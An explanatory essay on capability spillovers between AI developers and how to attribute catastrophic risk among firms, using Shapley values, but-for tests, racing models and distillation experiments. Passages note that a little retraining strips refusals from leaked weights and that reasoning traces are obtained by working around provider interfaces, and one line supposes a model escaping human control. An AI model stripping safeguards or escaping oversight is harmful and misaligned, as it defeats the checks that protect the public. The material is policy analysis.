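# Capability spillovers between AI developers and the attribution of risk

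## What capability spillovers are and what it means to attribute risk

A capability spillover is a gain in one AI developer's capabilities that comes from another developer's work, and that the other developer is not fully paid for or does not fully control. The developer whose advance spreads is the originating developer, or originator, and a developer whose models improve as a result is a follower. The term comes from economics, where a spillover is the benefit that other firms get from one firm's research. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a research group that tracks AI trends, cites an estimate that when other firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%, a firm's market value rises by 2 to 3%.

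Capability gains spread in every direction, though public debate mostly concerns Chinese companies learning from American ones. Researchers move both ways between OpenAI and its smaller French rival Mistral. The largest companies read academic papers and study the open models of competitors that have far fewer chips.

Capability spillovers complicate safety because the firm whose work made a dangerous capability possible may not be the firm whose model does the damage. Companies and regulators have begun to ask how much risk each developer's models impose on everyone else. To answer, they need a way to attribute risk to individual developers.

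### How a modern model is made

To train a model, developers first collect text, images and code from across the internet, clean them and remove duplicates. In pre-training, they feed this material to a neural network, a very large web of adjustable connections. Whenever the network wrongly predicts what comes next, an algorithm slightly changes the strengths of the connections, which are called weights. Anyone who has the weights can run and modify the model. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by an international group of experts, and building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

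The resulting base model knows a great deal but is not yet very useful. Post-training makes it useful, mainly through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further to imitate chosen example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems and developers reward the attempts that succeed, such as a program that passes its tests. Many recent models write out a reasoning trace, a step-by-step text, before the final answer, and reinforcement learning strengthens the kinds of steps that tend to lead to successful answers. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes how the stages improve one another: a well fine-tuned model solves more of the problems in reinforcement learning, so it learns from harder ones, and developers can use what it has learned to pre-train its successor.

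Most of the compute (the calculation that chips perform) that AI companies buy goes to experiments, as Epoch AI points out, because developers have to find out which ideas still work at large scale. A follower who can skip some of those experiments saves a lot of money.

Developers train refusals into a model's weights during post-training, then add input filters, output filters, monitoring and account controls around the finished model. These added safeguards are software on the developer's servers, so they stay there when the model is moved elsewhere.

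### Four channels

In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, the policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) divides what an AI company has to protect into the model and three inputs: algorithms, data and hardware. Models, algorithms and data are information, which is easy to copy. Chips are harder to copy, and even a stolen chip design is of little use without access to an advanced factory. So a follower has to find its own compute in every spillover channel, though the amount it needs varies enormously.

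| Channel | What it carries | Did the originator choose it? | Can the originator reverse it? | What the follower must still supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Methods | Yes | No | Data, engineers, trial runs, full training compute |
| Distillation | Behaviour, in the form of outputs | It chose to offer access, and often forbade this use | It can close accounts, but cannot recall outputs | A base model, training compute, usually its own reinforcement learning |
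| Weights | The whole model | Yes for a release, no for a leak or theft | No, once copies exist | Chips to run it, and a little training to change it |
| People | Unwritten know-how, including what failed | Rarely | No | Nearly everything except the know-how |

A company that learns a rival's published method still has to implement it. Epoch AI estimates that even a company that understood a new technique on the day of its release would need a fresh training run of perhaps three months, and the leader would continue to advance during that time. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers, still spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which they would probably not do if other developers' papers had established which ideas work. A company can also help its rivals without publishing a method, because showing that something is possible tells them that the effort is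 likely to succeed, and they then invest heavily in it. Few companies can sell a product while hiding that it exists, so the "yes" in the table includes many disclosures that companies did not particularly want to make.

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In the version researchers introduced in 2015, the student learned from the probabilities the teacher assigned to all possible outputs. The word now also covers training on text that a follower has bought through a public interface. According to CNAS, a follower can have the teacher write training examples, extract its reasoning traces, have it clean other data, or have it grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning. In the last case, the student improves because of the teacher's judgement but may never see any text the teacher wrote.

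As Toner told the senators, distillation lets a developer speed up or skip phases of the work, but not take a model wholesale. It also needs an existing teacher model, so it cannot by itself push the best models further. What the follower gains depends on how many outputs it collects and how much compute it has to train on them, according to the *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers. The forum distinguishes authorised distillation, which happens inside one company or under a permissive licence, from adversarial distillation, which usually breaks the teacher's terms of use. It also warns that a student model can keep strong coding ability while learning little, if any, of its teacher's safety training. This happens because a follower that asks only programming questions collects hardly any refusals for the student to learn from.

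If the originator closes the follower's accounts, the follower can no longer distil from the originator's model, but it keeps the capabilities it has already gained. Other developers can in turn distil from the follower's model, and the originator can't stop them by closing accounts.

Anyone who obtains a leading model's weights, a file of several terabytes, gets the model's abilities without needing the research team, the months of work or the training budget. Websites that host models can take the file down, which deters casual users, but anyone who kept a copy can share it again, and the developer cannot make them install a safety fix. The model's refusals are copied with the weights, but a modest amount of retraining on harmful examples can remove them. Some safeguards are more durable. Careful filtering of the training data leaves the model with less dangerous knowledge to extract, and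 *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) names it as the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after release.

The knowledge that people carry is harder to identify. According to Toner, an algorithmic secret may take only a sentence or two to state, and such secrets often pass between companies and countries when researchers change jobs. Researchers also learn from failed approaches that papers seldom describe. Since experiments use most of the compute, a new colleague who can say that an approach has been tried and breaks at scale may be very valuable. Employers can offer better pay or impose confidentiality terms, but researchers who leave still remember what they learned.

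Followers rarely rely on one channel. A company may read the papers, hire two of the people who wrote them and buy outputs from the model they built. Its staff might then struggle to say which helped most.

### Attributing risk to a firm

Risk is usually defined as a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. To attribute risk to a firm, the firm or a regulator estimates the risk from the firm's models and compares the estimate with a limit. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, describe how older industries do this. Under American aviation rules, failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above one in ten thousand per plant as unacceptable, and below one in a million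 as broadly acceptable. If the estimate is above the limit, the company adds safety measures and estimates again. A regulator who wanted to cap the total danger from all AI developers could give each one a risk share, a part of the total tolerated risk, but the shares don't add up correctly when capabilities spill over from one developer to another.

These limits suit aircraft and reactors because each has an operator, and using one doesn't give someone the means to build another. Risk is harder to attribute in AI because a developer can train a new model on an existing model's answers. Estimates of AI risk are also unreliable, so Koessler and colleagues advise companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds, which use a model's abilities as a proxy for its risk and set the levels at which it needs stronger protection.

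A firm's risk estimate also depends on what the firm remembers to count. In February 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a risk report that rated one of the risks from its models as very low. It later corrected that rating to low after finding that it had overlooked the platforms on which contractors rate its models' answers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Those platforms were part of Anthropic's own operations, and a rival's model that had learned from Claude's outputs would be much harder for the company to notice.

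Absolute risk is the whole risk that a model poses, whatever other models exist. Marginal risk is the difference a model makes against a stated baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists several baselines in use: what people can do unaided, the world at some earlier date, the company's own previous model, or the models that competitors already offer. Marginal risk is generally easier to measure, because catastrophes are rare, while comparisons with a baseline can be made often. But the result can change completely with the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the most dangerous models already available. Against the second baseline, every new model can seem to add little risk even as the total rises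 to an unacceptable level. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that developers have no shared baseline.

Spillovers make the competitor baseline especially unreliable, because an originator's own advance can raise it. Suppose a follower matches a leading model by training on its outputs. The leader's next model then adds less risk compared with what competitors offer, partly because the follower learned from the leader's earlier model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines marginal risk analysis by reference to risks "unavoidably posed" by other AI systems. The word "unavoidably" matters here, because if another system got its abilities from Anthropic's outputs, someone could have avoided at least part of the risk it poses.

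### Three firms and one harm

Suppose Firm A discovers a better way to train models on long technical problems. It publishes the method and sells access to the resulting model, which is trained to refuse harmful requests and has filters as a further safeguard. Firm B reads the paper, buys many answers from A's model in violation of A's terms, and trains its own model on them. B also trains its model to refuse harmful requests, and it publishes the weights online. Firm C downloads B's model. C's customers dislike the refusals, so C trains the model to stop refusing and offers it without filters or monitoring. One of those customers uses it to do serious harm.

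In absolute terms, C's model did the damage. But compared with B's open model, C only removed some refusals, which a determined customer could have done alone. B can say that a model of similar ability was already on sale, and A can say that its own model would have refused the request. All three may be right about what they each added, even though the harm happened. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves open who should be held responsible when someone modifies an open-weight model for harmful ends.

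An investigator would also need to know how much of B's skill came from A, since B may have had most of it already. The clean test would be to train B's model once with A's outputs and once without them, but CNAS notes that outside analysts lack the base model, the private training data and the collected outputs, and that such runs can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Benchmark scores do not settle the question either, because a follower that is unusually good at what A's model does best may have distilled those skills or may have focused its own work on them. Researchers are developing tests of model heritage, which check whether one model is a fine-tuned or distilled version of another. Such a test could establish that B's model was derived from A's, but not how much of its skill came from A.

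Timing matters as much as quantity when attributing risk. If B's researchers would have reached the same point on their own a little later, A brought the danger forward by that interval, and it seems wrong to hold A responsible for everything B's model does from then on. That interval could still be the dangerous part if defenders needed the time to prepare.

A's safety filters stayed on its own servers. B learned from A's paper how to build the capability, but may not have learned how to contain it. C received B's refusal training along with the model weights, then removed it. If B had filtered the most dangerous material out of its training data, C would have unlocked less by removing the refusals.

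The last question is who could have stopped it. A could have withheld the paper or noticed the bulk purchases, but if B bought A's answers through a cloud company, that company handled the requests and A may have seen few or none of them. B alone decided to post the weights, and nobody could recall them afterward. C could still have kept the refusals. A party's ability to stop the outcome need not match its contribution to it. The cloud company contributed nothing to the method but may have had the best view of B's purchases.

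## Why spillovers make separate risk shares fail to add up

Risk shares work if the risk from a developer's models depends only on what that developer does. Let rᵢ be the yearly probability that developer i's models cause a catastrophe, and let xᵢ stand for everything developer i chooses: what it trains, what it releases, how well it guards the result. Total risk is then

R = r₁(x₁) + r₂(x₂) + … + rₙ(xₙ)

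If the shares sum to the limit and every developer stays within its own, the total stays within the limit too, and no developer has to know anything about the others. (Probabilities don't strictly add, because two firms could each cause a disaster in the same year. But independent risks of 0.4% and 0.9% combine to 1.296%, so for small risks the plain sum of 1.3% is close enough.)

If developer j learns from developer i, j's risk becomes rⱼ(xⱼ, xᵢ), so i's choices affect the total both through i's own models and through j's. A share that limits rᵢ covers only the first effect.

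### Two firms and a limit of 1%

Suppose a regulator splits a risk limit of 1% a year evenly between two new firms, again called A and B. A's own models carry a risk of 0.4%, and B's carry 0.3% as long as B works alone. Then B adopts an advance made by A, and B's risk rises to 0.9%. The total is now 1.3%, although the risk from A's own models stayed within its 0.5% share.

The scheme still works if someone can make B bring its risk back down, since B is over its 0.5% share and the regulator knows whom to correct. Knowing this helps much less if B is in a country outside the scheme or has already posted its weights. In those cases, A's decision was the last point at which anyone could have intervened, yet A's yearly check gives 0.4% whether A guards its advance or gives it away.

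So the regulator might try to count A's effect on B by using each firm's but-for contribution, which is how much total risk would fall if that firm had not acted. Without A, its own 0.4 disappears and B drops back to 0.3, so the total falls from 1.3 to 0.3 and A's contribution is 1.0. Without B, only A's 0.4 remains, so B's contribution is 0.9. The two contributions add up to 1.9, although the total risk is only 1.3. The extra 0.6 is the risk that needed both firms, which is counted once in each firm's contribution.

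Each but-for figure is correct for one firm, but the two can't serve as shares of the total risk. They can even put firms over their limits when the total risk is within its limit. If A's own risk were 0.2%, and B's were 0.2% alone and 0.6% with A's advance, the total would be 0.8%, under the 1% limit. Yet each firm's but-for contribution would be 0.6%, above its 0.5% half of the limit.

The Shapley value, a method from cooperative game theory, avoids the double counting. Each firm's share is the average risk it adds when the firms enter one at a time, taken over every possible order. The calculation needs the total risk with neither firm active (0), with A alone (0.4), with B alone (0.3) and with both (1.3).

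| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| B, then A | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.7 | 0.6 |

These figures sum to 1.3 because Shapley values always sum to the actual total. So if every firm's Shapley value is within its share, the total must be within the limit.

In effect, each firm keeps its stand-alone risk and takes half of the shared 0.6. The split is equal because the method gives both orders the same weight, not because of any fact about A or B. The method therefore can't reflect the view that B deserves more of the blame because it chose to use the advance and chose its own safeguards. A's Shapley value also depends on B's conduct. If B weakens its safeguards and its risk goes from 0.9 to 1.5, A's value rises from 0.7 to 1.0, even though A has done nothing.

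The same leftover appears within a single AI system. In *CENTRY*, Banerjee and Raju (2026) divide a system's risk among its data, hardware and models, and give each part a budget. They call this an operational allocation, do not claim that the parts are causally independent, and account for interactions through the rating procedure. This convention can work for an engineer, but competing firms with money at stake would probably dispute it.

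### Two originators with the same advance

Suppose a third developer, C, independently makes the same advance as A, and B could have learned it from either. If either A or C had not disclosed the advance, B would still have learned it from the other. The but-for contributions of A and C to B's extra risk of 0.6 are therefore both zero.

Williams and colleagues give an analogy in which a man works at five asbestos mines and exposure at any two is enough to cause his cancer. No mine could have prevented the cancer just by protecting its own workers, so none is liable under a but-for test. Some courts drop the test in such cases and hold every mine liable.

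The Shapley value does better here. Three firms can arrive in six orders, and the extra 0.6 appears once B and at least one originator are present. A completes that pair only in the order B, A, C, and C only in the order B, C, A. B completes it in the other four. So A and C each get a sixth of 0.6, or 0.1, and B gets 0.4. With n originators, each gets 0.6 divided by n(n + 1). Nine originators would get less than 0.01 each and 0.06 in total, leaving 0.54 for B.

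In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern (2004) instead define an act's degree of responsibility for an outcome as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on that act. If a candidate wins 6–5, each supporter has a degree of 1, because changing one vote reverses the result. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other votes must change first, so each supporter has a degree of 1/6. For B's extra risk, A and C each have a degree of 1/2, because the risk depends on either one's advance only once the other's is removed, and B has a degree of 1. In the asbestos case, each mine owner has a degree of 1/4.

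| Measure, applied to the extra 0.6 | A | C | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| But-for contribution | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Shapley value | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Degree of responsibility × 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

The last row is only for comparison. Degrees of responsibility measure how closely an event depended on an act, and they need not sum to one.

Degrees of responsibility can, however, reflect what actually happened, which the Shapley value cannot. Chockler and Halpern discuss two children, Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first, and Billy's would have broken the bottle a moment later. If the causal model includes whose rock hit, Billy's degree of responsibility is zero, while Suzy's is 1/2 or 1 depending on which hypothetical situations one allows. Similarly, if B trained on A's outputs but could have used C's, then C has no responsibility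 for the result. The Shapley value would still give C 0.1, because it depends only on the totals for each combination of firms. Evidence about which channel B used can therefore change a firm's degree of responsibility but not its Shapley value.

Chockler and Halpern also distinguish responsibility from blame, which they define as the degree of responsibility an agent should have expected before acting. In their example, a firing squad has ten marksmen, and only one rifle has live bullets, but nobody knows which. The marksman with that rifle is fully responsible for the death, while each of the ten has a 1/10 degree of blame. Suppose A was sure that B would use its paper and thought there was a 25% chance that C would disclose the same method. A's degree of blame would be 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 1/2, or about 0.88, whether or not C then disclosed it. A court or regulator could also base the calculation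 on what A ought to have known.

### Seven months early

So far the example has assumed that B would never have made the advance by itself. Suppose instead that B would have made it after seven months, so that A only brought the extra risk forward. In the first year, B carries the extra 0.6 for twelve months instead of the five it would have without A, an excess of 0.6 × 7/12 = 0.35. A's but-for contribution for that year is therefore 0.4 + 0.35 = 0.75, instead of 1.0. From the second year on, it is only A's own 0.4.

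This calculation spreads the risk evenly over the year, which may understate A's contribution. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models laboratories whose safety knowledge grows with time, so that a year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the hazard at any given capability to about 36% of its earlier level. If B's extra risk faded at that rate while still totalling 0.6 over the year, about 70% of it would fall in the first seven months, and the excess would be 0.42. Gan fitted the rate to a scenario rather than measuring it, but a decline is plausible wherever defenders are still learning.

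The excess might also last longer than the seven months. If B uses its head start to reach the next advance sooner, some of the lead carries over, and A's contribution shrinks gradually instead of vanishing. Measured lags between leading and following models can't establish the length of the interval, because they include the effect of whatever help the followers had.

### What a regulator would have to know

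In the two-firm Shapley calculation, only the total of 1.3 describes the actual world, and even that is an estimate. The other totals describe worlds in which A or B never acted. With ten developers there are 1,024 combinations, only one of which can be observed. Even an expensive rerun of B's training without A's outputs would not show what B's staff would have invented, or whom they would have hired, had they known those outputs were unavailable. Chockler and Halpern likewise assume that everything relevant about how the world works is already known.

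Gan models three racing laboratories that face a 75% chance of catastrophe, and asks how much of it comes from the contest for commercial leadership and how much from each laboratory ignoring the harm it does to the others. The chance falls to 12% without the contest, to 33% if the laboratories stop ignoring that harm, and to 6% with both changes. Removing the contest first therefore accounts for 63 points of the 69-point drop, or 91%, while removing it second accounts for only 27 points, or 39%. The average over the two orders is 65%, calculated the same way as A's 0.7. Gan could compute all four cases because they come from equations, but a regulator would know only one, and the other three would be open to dispute.

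"Without A" is also ambiguous. Total risk would be 1.0 lower if A had never built its model, but only 0.6 lower if A had built it and withheld the method from B. A rule about whether to train the model at all should use 1.0, and a rule about publication or security should use 0.6.

Adding up the firms' risks may be wrong. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes that the hazard depends only on how far the most capable firm is ahead of safety research. Under this assumption, a firm that catches up with the leader adds no risk. Once two firms are tied for the lead, neither has any but-for contribution, because removing either one would leave the hazard unchanged. The assumption suits a disaster that the first sufficiently capable system would cause, but it suits misuse poorly because a criminal may prefer a weaker model with fewer safeguards.

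Williams and colleagues sort the cases similarly. Harms from bad medical advice grow with the number of people using careless models. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, a second such model could double that risk, and two escaped models might make each other more dangerous. For misuse, a second unguarded model adds no risk only if criminals already know about the first, can easily switch to it and gain nothing by combining the two. They doubt that these conditions usually hold.

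### How each rule changes behaviour

Suppose each firm pays a charge in proportion to the risk the rule assigns it, and A can keep its advance from reaching B by publishing less and screening its customers.

If A answers only for its own models, it saves nothing by doing so. B pays for the whole extra 0.6, so B has good reason to add safeguards if someone can collect from B.

Under a but-for charge, A avoids paying for 0.6 points of risk by keeping the advance in-house, which is exactly the amount of risk it prevents. Economists generally want a charge to work like this, with each firm facing the full effect of its own choice. But the firms together pay for 1.9 points of risk when only 1.3 exist. A would also pay for the spillover's harm without being paid for its benefits, so it might hold back research that would have done others a lot of good.

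Shapley charges add up to the total risk but give developers weaker incentives to reduce it. If A keeps its advance from spreading, it avoids the charge on only 0.3 points. A won't do so if the effort costs as much as the charge on 0.4 points, even though it would remove 0.6 points of risk. B also pays for only 0.3 points when it adopts an advance that adds 0.6.

The ranking changes when C has the same advance. A but-for charge then gives neither originator any reason to be careful, although together they could prevent the whole 0.6, and each would prefer the other to publish first. The Shapley value does give each of them a reason to secure its advance. If A does so, it avoids its 0.1 share of the extra risk, and C's share rises from 0.1 to 0.3, which triples C's incentive to do the same.

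A rule that counts only the months gained rewards A for claiming that B was close to developing the capability itself, and such claims are hard to refute. Williams and colleagues point out that a company sees little of its rivals' real capabilities or safeguards, and that bias and commercial pressure may lead it to assume the worst about them.

Some sharing is worth encouraging. *The IAEA Solution* analyses pacts in which a leader shares some technical discoveries and a laggard agrees in return not to pursue one kind of technology. Charging the leader for everything the laggard learned would penalise such a pact unless the leader also received credit for the danger avoided when the laggard gave up that technology.

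### What firms do when they know how close a rival is

The worked example held A's own risk, r_A, at 0.4 whatever B did. But A may take more risks once B has caught up, and then r_A also depends on B.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of this. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The parameter e measures enmity between teams. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own.

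With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 2, their formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows either team's capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if both know both. In the last case, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. A leader that is ahead by 0.6 therefore accepts a 40% chance of disaster. If a spillover cuts the lead to 0.2, the leader accepts an 80% chance, and none of the increase comes from the follower's model.

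Even in this model, more information sometimes lowers the risk. With e and μ both at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78% when teams know only their own capability and 67% when they know each other's. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) explains why openness can either raise or lower the risk. Rivals take fewer risks when they learn that they are far apart, and more when they learn that they are close. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the best score always wins, whereas Emery-Xu and his co-authors allow for luck. In the model with luck, openness raises the risk only when a small lead almost guarantees victory.

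Emery-Xu and colleagues also model the case where the loser's carelessness can cause the disaster too, as it can when capabilities spill over. Each side then gets less of the benefit of its own caution, so it takes less care. When neither side knows its capability, enmity is 0.9 and both sides count equally, safety falls to 55% of its former level, unless it was at its maximum. Catching up can also change whether a laggard takes part. In the *Safety Not Guaranteed* model, a moderately hostile laggard avoids a risky technology until it catches up with the leader. When hostility is intense, the effect can reverse, because a laggard that is far behind may gamble.

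In the first two of these models, each side chooses its safety level once, so nobody can reward a rival for holding back. Fudenberg and Koh let two firms adjust their speed continuously while watching each other. When the hazard is low, racing is the only equilibrium. When it is high, firms that care only about profit slow down together, because a disaster would end the profits of both, and in between either can happen. If firms can hide their internal models for a while before release, slowing down becomes harder to sustain in that middle range, because a firm that secretly speeds up can build a lead before its rival responds. In this model, knowing about a rival's progress makes the race safer, whereas the usual lesson from Armstrong and colleagues is that it makes the race more dangerous.

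The same economists reach a more mixed result when stopping is permanent. In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops cannot restart. If rivals notice a stop too slowly, the firms can keep each other racing until disaster. Faster detection helps in the end, but it also tempts each firm to wait for the other to stop first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is bleaker and concludes that the size of a shared catastrophe does not affect whether a player delays. In its model, the winner gets a huge prize and anyone later gets little. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms earn money until disaster strikes, so both have something to lose. Which model fits AI depends largely on how much a firm in second place can still expect to earn.

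In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two racing laboratories and 75% with three. In the main version of the model, an extra laboratory adds danger only if it changes how fast the others go. A spillover that turned a distant follower into a third contender could therefore raise the total by 22 percentage points purely by making everyone race harder.

Complete spillover has the opposite effect. If every laboratory published every capability finding at once, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full hazard that its research added. They would slow to the pace they would have chosen jointly, taking about 69 months to make the progress that racing laboratories make in 18. As Gan acknowledges, real publication is late and incomplete, and it also reaches foreign rivals. The model also covers only loss of control during development, not harm from criminals who read the same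 papers.

People in a laboratory race respond to their rivals. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 participants play in pairs, choosing each round between a safe step and a faster, better-paid unsafe one. Unsafe steps raised a player's own chance of a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Players behaved no differently at 60% than at 90%. They were more likely to choose the unsafe step if their opponent had just done so, with odds about 1.8 times as high in the fullest analysis. Players who were ahead tended to be more careful, but that effect was statistically weaker. The researchers found these patterns only after their planned comparisons had found no effect. A setback hurt only the player who had it, so the experiment shows how people react to a rival's risk-taking but does not test whether a shared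 danger would restrain them.

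## Experiments on how much a model learns from another model's outputs

Outsiders cannot retrain a leading model with a rival's outputs removed to measure what those outputs contributed, but researchers have run experiments close to this with small open models. The gain to the model being trained (the student) depends partly on how much information from the model producing the outputs (the teacher) is used in training.

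### Ways to learn from a teacher

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) trained small networks to match the probabilities of larger ones. They worked on images and speech, but the method also applies to text. They recognized that the probabilities a larger network assigns to wrong answers contain information that the correct label alone does not. For example, an image classifier may give a picture of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times higher than the chance of its being a carrot.

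A confident teacher gives wrong answers probabilities so close to zero that the student barely learns from them. Hinton and colleagues therefore divide the logits by a temperature T:

pᵢ = exp(vᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ/T)

Here vᵢ is the teacher's logit for option i. If three options have logits of 6, 3 and 0, their probabilities are 95%, 5% and 0.2% at T = 1, but 67%, 24% and 9% at T = 3. The student's probabilities, q, come from the same formula with its own logits. Training then minimises

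L = (1 − λ) · T² · H(p, q) + λ · H(y, q₁)

where H(p, q) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ, which is smallest when the student matches the teacher. The second term compares the correct answer, y, with the student's probabilities at T = 1, and usually gets a small weight λ. A higher temperature weakens the first term's effect on training by about 1/T², so the factor T² restores it.

On a test of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one trained alone made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. The researchers also trained a small network this way with every 3 removed from its training images. After they adjusted a single number in the small network, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, because it had learned what a 3 looks like from the large network's probabilities for images of other digits.

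A company that sells access to a closed model usually returns only text. Another developer can still use that text to train its own model, the student, to assign probability 1 to each token the closed model, the teacher, wrote. If the developer can also get the teacher's reasoning traces, the student learns to produce the working as well as the answer. Providers often hide these traces. Nathan Lambert (2026), in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, says that developers get them by working around the interface's intended behaviour, and that the data would be very hard to train on without them.

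The follower can also use the teacher as a grader during reinforcement learning through a text interface, but it pays for every attempt. Lambert considers the strongest models too expensive for this and their grades too messy to help much.

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text, and the teacher computes the probability it would have given each token. Training reduces the average of log q − log p over those tokens, where q is the student's probability and p is the teacher's, so the student becomes less likely to write tokens that the teacher gives a low probability. The student gets a signal at every token, whereas reinforcement learning usually gives one reward for a whole attempt. *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), Hugging Face's overview of published training recipes, says that Qwen3's developers reported better results than with reinforcement learning, using about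 a tenth of the chip time.

| Method | What the student learns from | Possible through a closed text interface? |
|---|---|---|
| Matching probabilities | The teacher's probability for every possible token | No |
| Training on completions | The teacher's finished answers | Yes |
| Training on reasoning traces | The teacher's working and answers | Only if the provider shows the working or fails to hide it |
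| Grading | The teacher's verdict on each attempt | Yes, for a fee per attempt |
| On-policy distillation | The teacher's probability for each token the student wrote | No |

On-policy distillation mostly happens inside one company. Developers train several copies of a base model as specialists in mathematics, coding and other fields, then distil them into one model. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) gave this procedure its usual name, multi-teacher on-policy distillation, and the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes merging twelve specialists this way. In *MOPD* (2026), the merged student closed 91–95% of the gap to its teachers in every field, but stable training depended on the teachers and the student having the same origin. So when a company's technical report mentions distillation, the teacher may well be one of the company's own models, in which case nothing has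 spilled over from a competitor.

### From copied style to copied reasoning

Early attempts to copy a closed model by training on its text were disappointing. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained "student" models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters (weights) on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from conversations with ChatGPT. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best student's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on factual questions, the 7-billion-parameter student's accuracy fell from 17% to 10% after training, while ChatGPT scored 31%. The students mainly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the student also did so 81% of the time, up from 13% before training.

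Narrow imitation worked better. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose to 22% after the same researchers trained it on about 6,000 questions and answers that ChatGPT had written to resemble the test. They concluded that fine-tuning mostly brings out knowledge a model already has, and that followers would gain more from better base models than from more imitation.

Base models improved, and followers gained access to long reasoning traces. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek reports that reinforcement learning alone raised a model's score on the AIME, a hard American high-school mathematics exam, from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek then built R1, a more polished reasoning model, used it to generate about 800,000 training samples, and fine-tuned smaller open models on them without any reinforcement learning. For comparison, it trained one of the same base models with more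 than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and no samples from R1.

| Model | Parameters | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (coding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 671 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
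| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 32 billion | 47.0% | 55.0% | 40.2% |

The two 32-billion-parameter models come close to the clean test of a but-for contribution. Training on R1's outputs took the base model about 26 points higher on the AIME and 7 points higher on GPQA than its own reinforcement learning did. If the alternative were no further training, the AIME difference would be about 56 points, because other researchers measured the base model at 16.8%. The contribution also depends on how good the follower's own methods are. A different team's reinforcement learning took the same base model to about 51% on the AIME, which would shrink the gap to about 22 points.

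In *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026) needed far fewer examples. They collected one R1 answer to each of the 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023 and fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter base model on these answers without removing the wrong ones. According to the study's earlier version, *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025), the student scored 50.0% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 8.3% for the base model and 33.3% for the best of three models that other teams had trained by reinforcement learning on between 8,000 and 57,000 problems.

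These 920 answers probably taught the model little new mathematics, because the base model could already solve 47% of the 2024 AIME problems with eight tries at each, though only 17% with a single try. Training on the answers changed how the model worked. Like R1, the trained model wrote "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively" when it doubted a step or switched approach, and its answers were roughly twelve times longer than the base model's. When the researchers blocked it from writing such words, its scores fell but remained comparable, so it had learned more than to use those words. The trained model also solved 83% of the problems within eight tries, compared with the base model's 47%.

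That fits the 2023 view that fine-tuning brings out what a model already has, though by 2025 base models had much more to bring out. A small purchase of outputs can therefore have a large effect if the follower already has a strong base model. Part of the resulting capability, and of the risk it creates, should then be attributed to that base model.

### What the follower's own recipe adds

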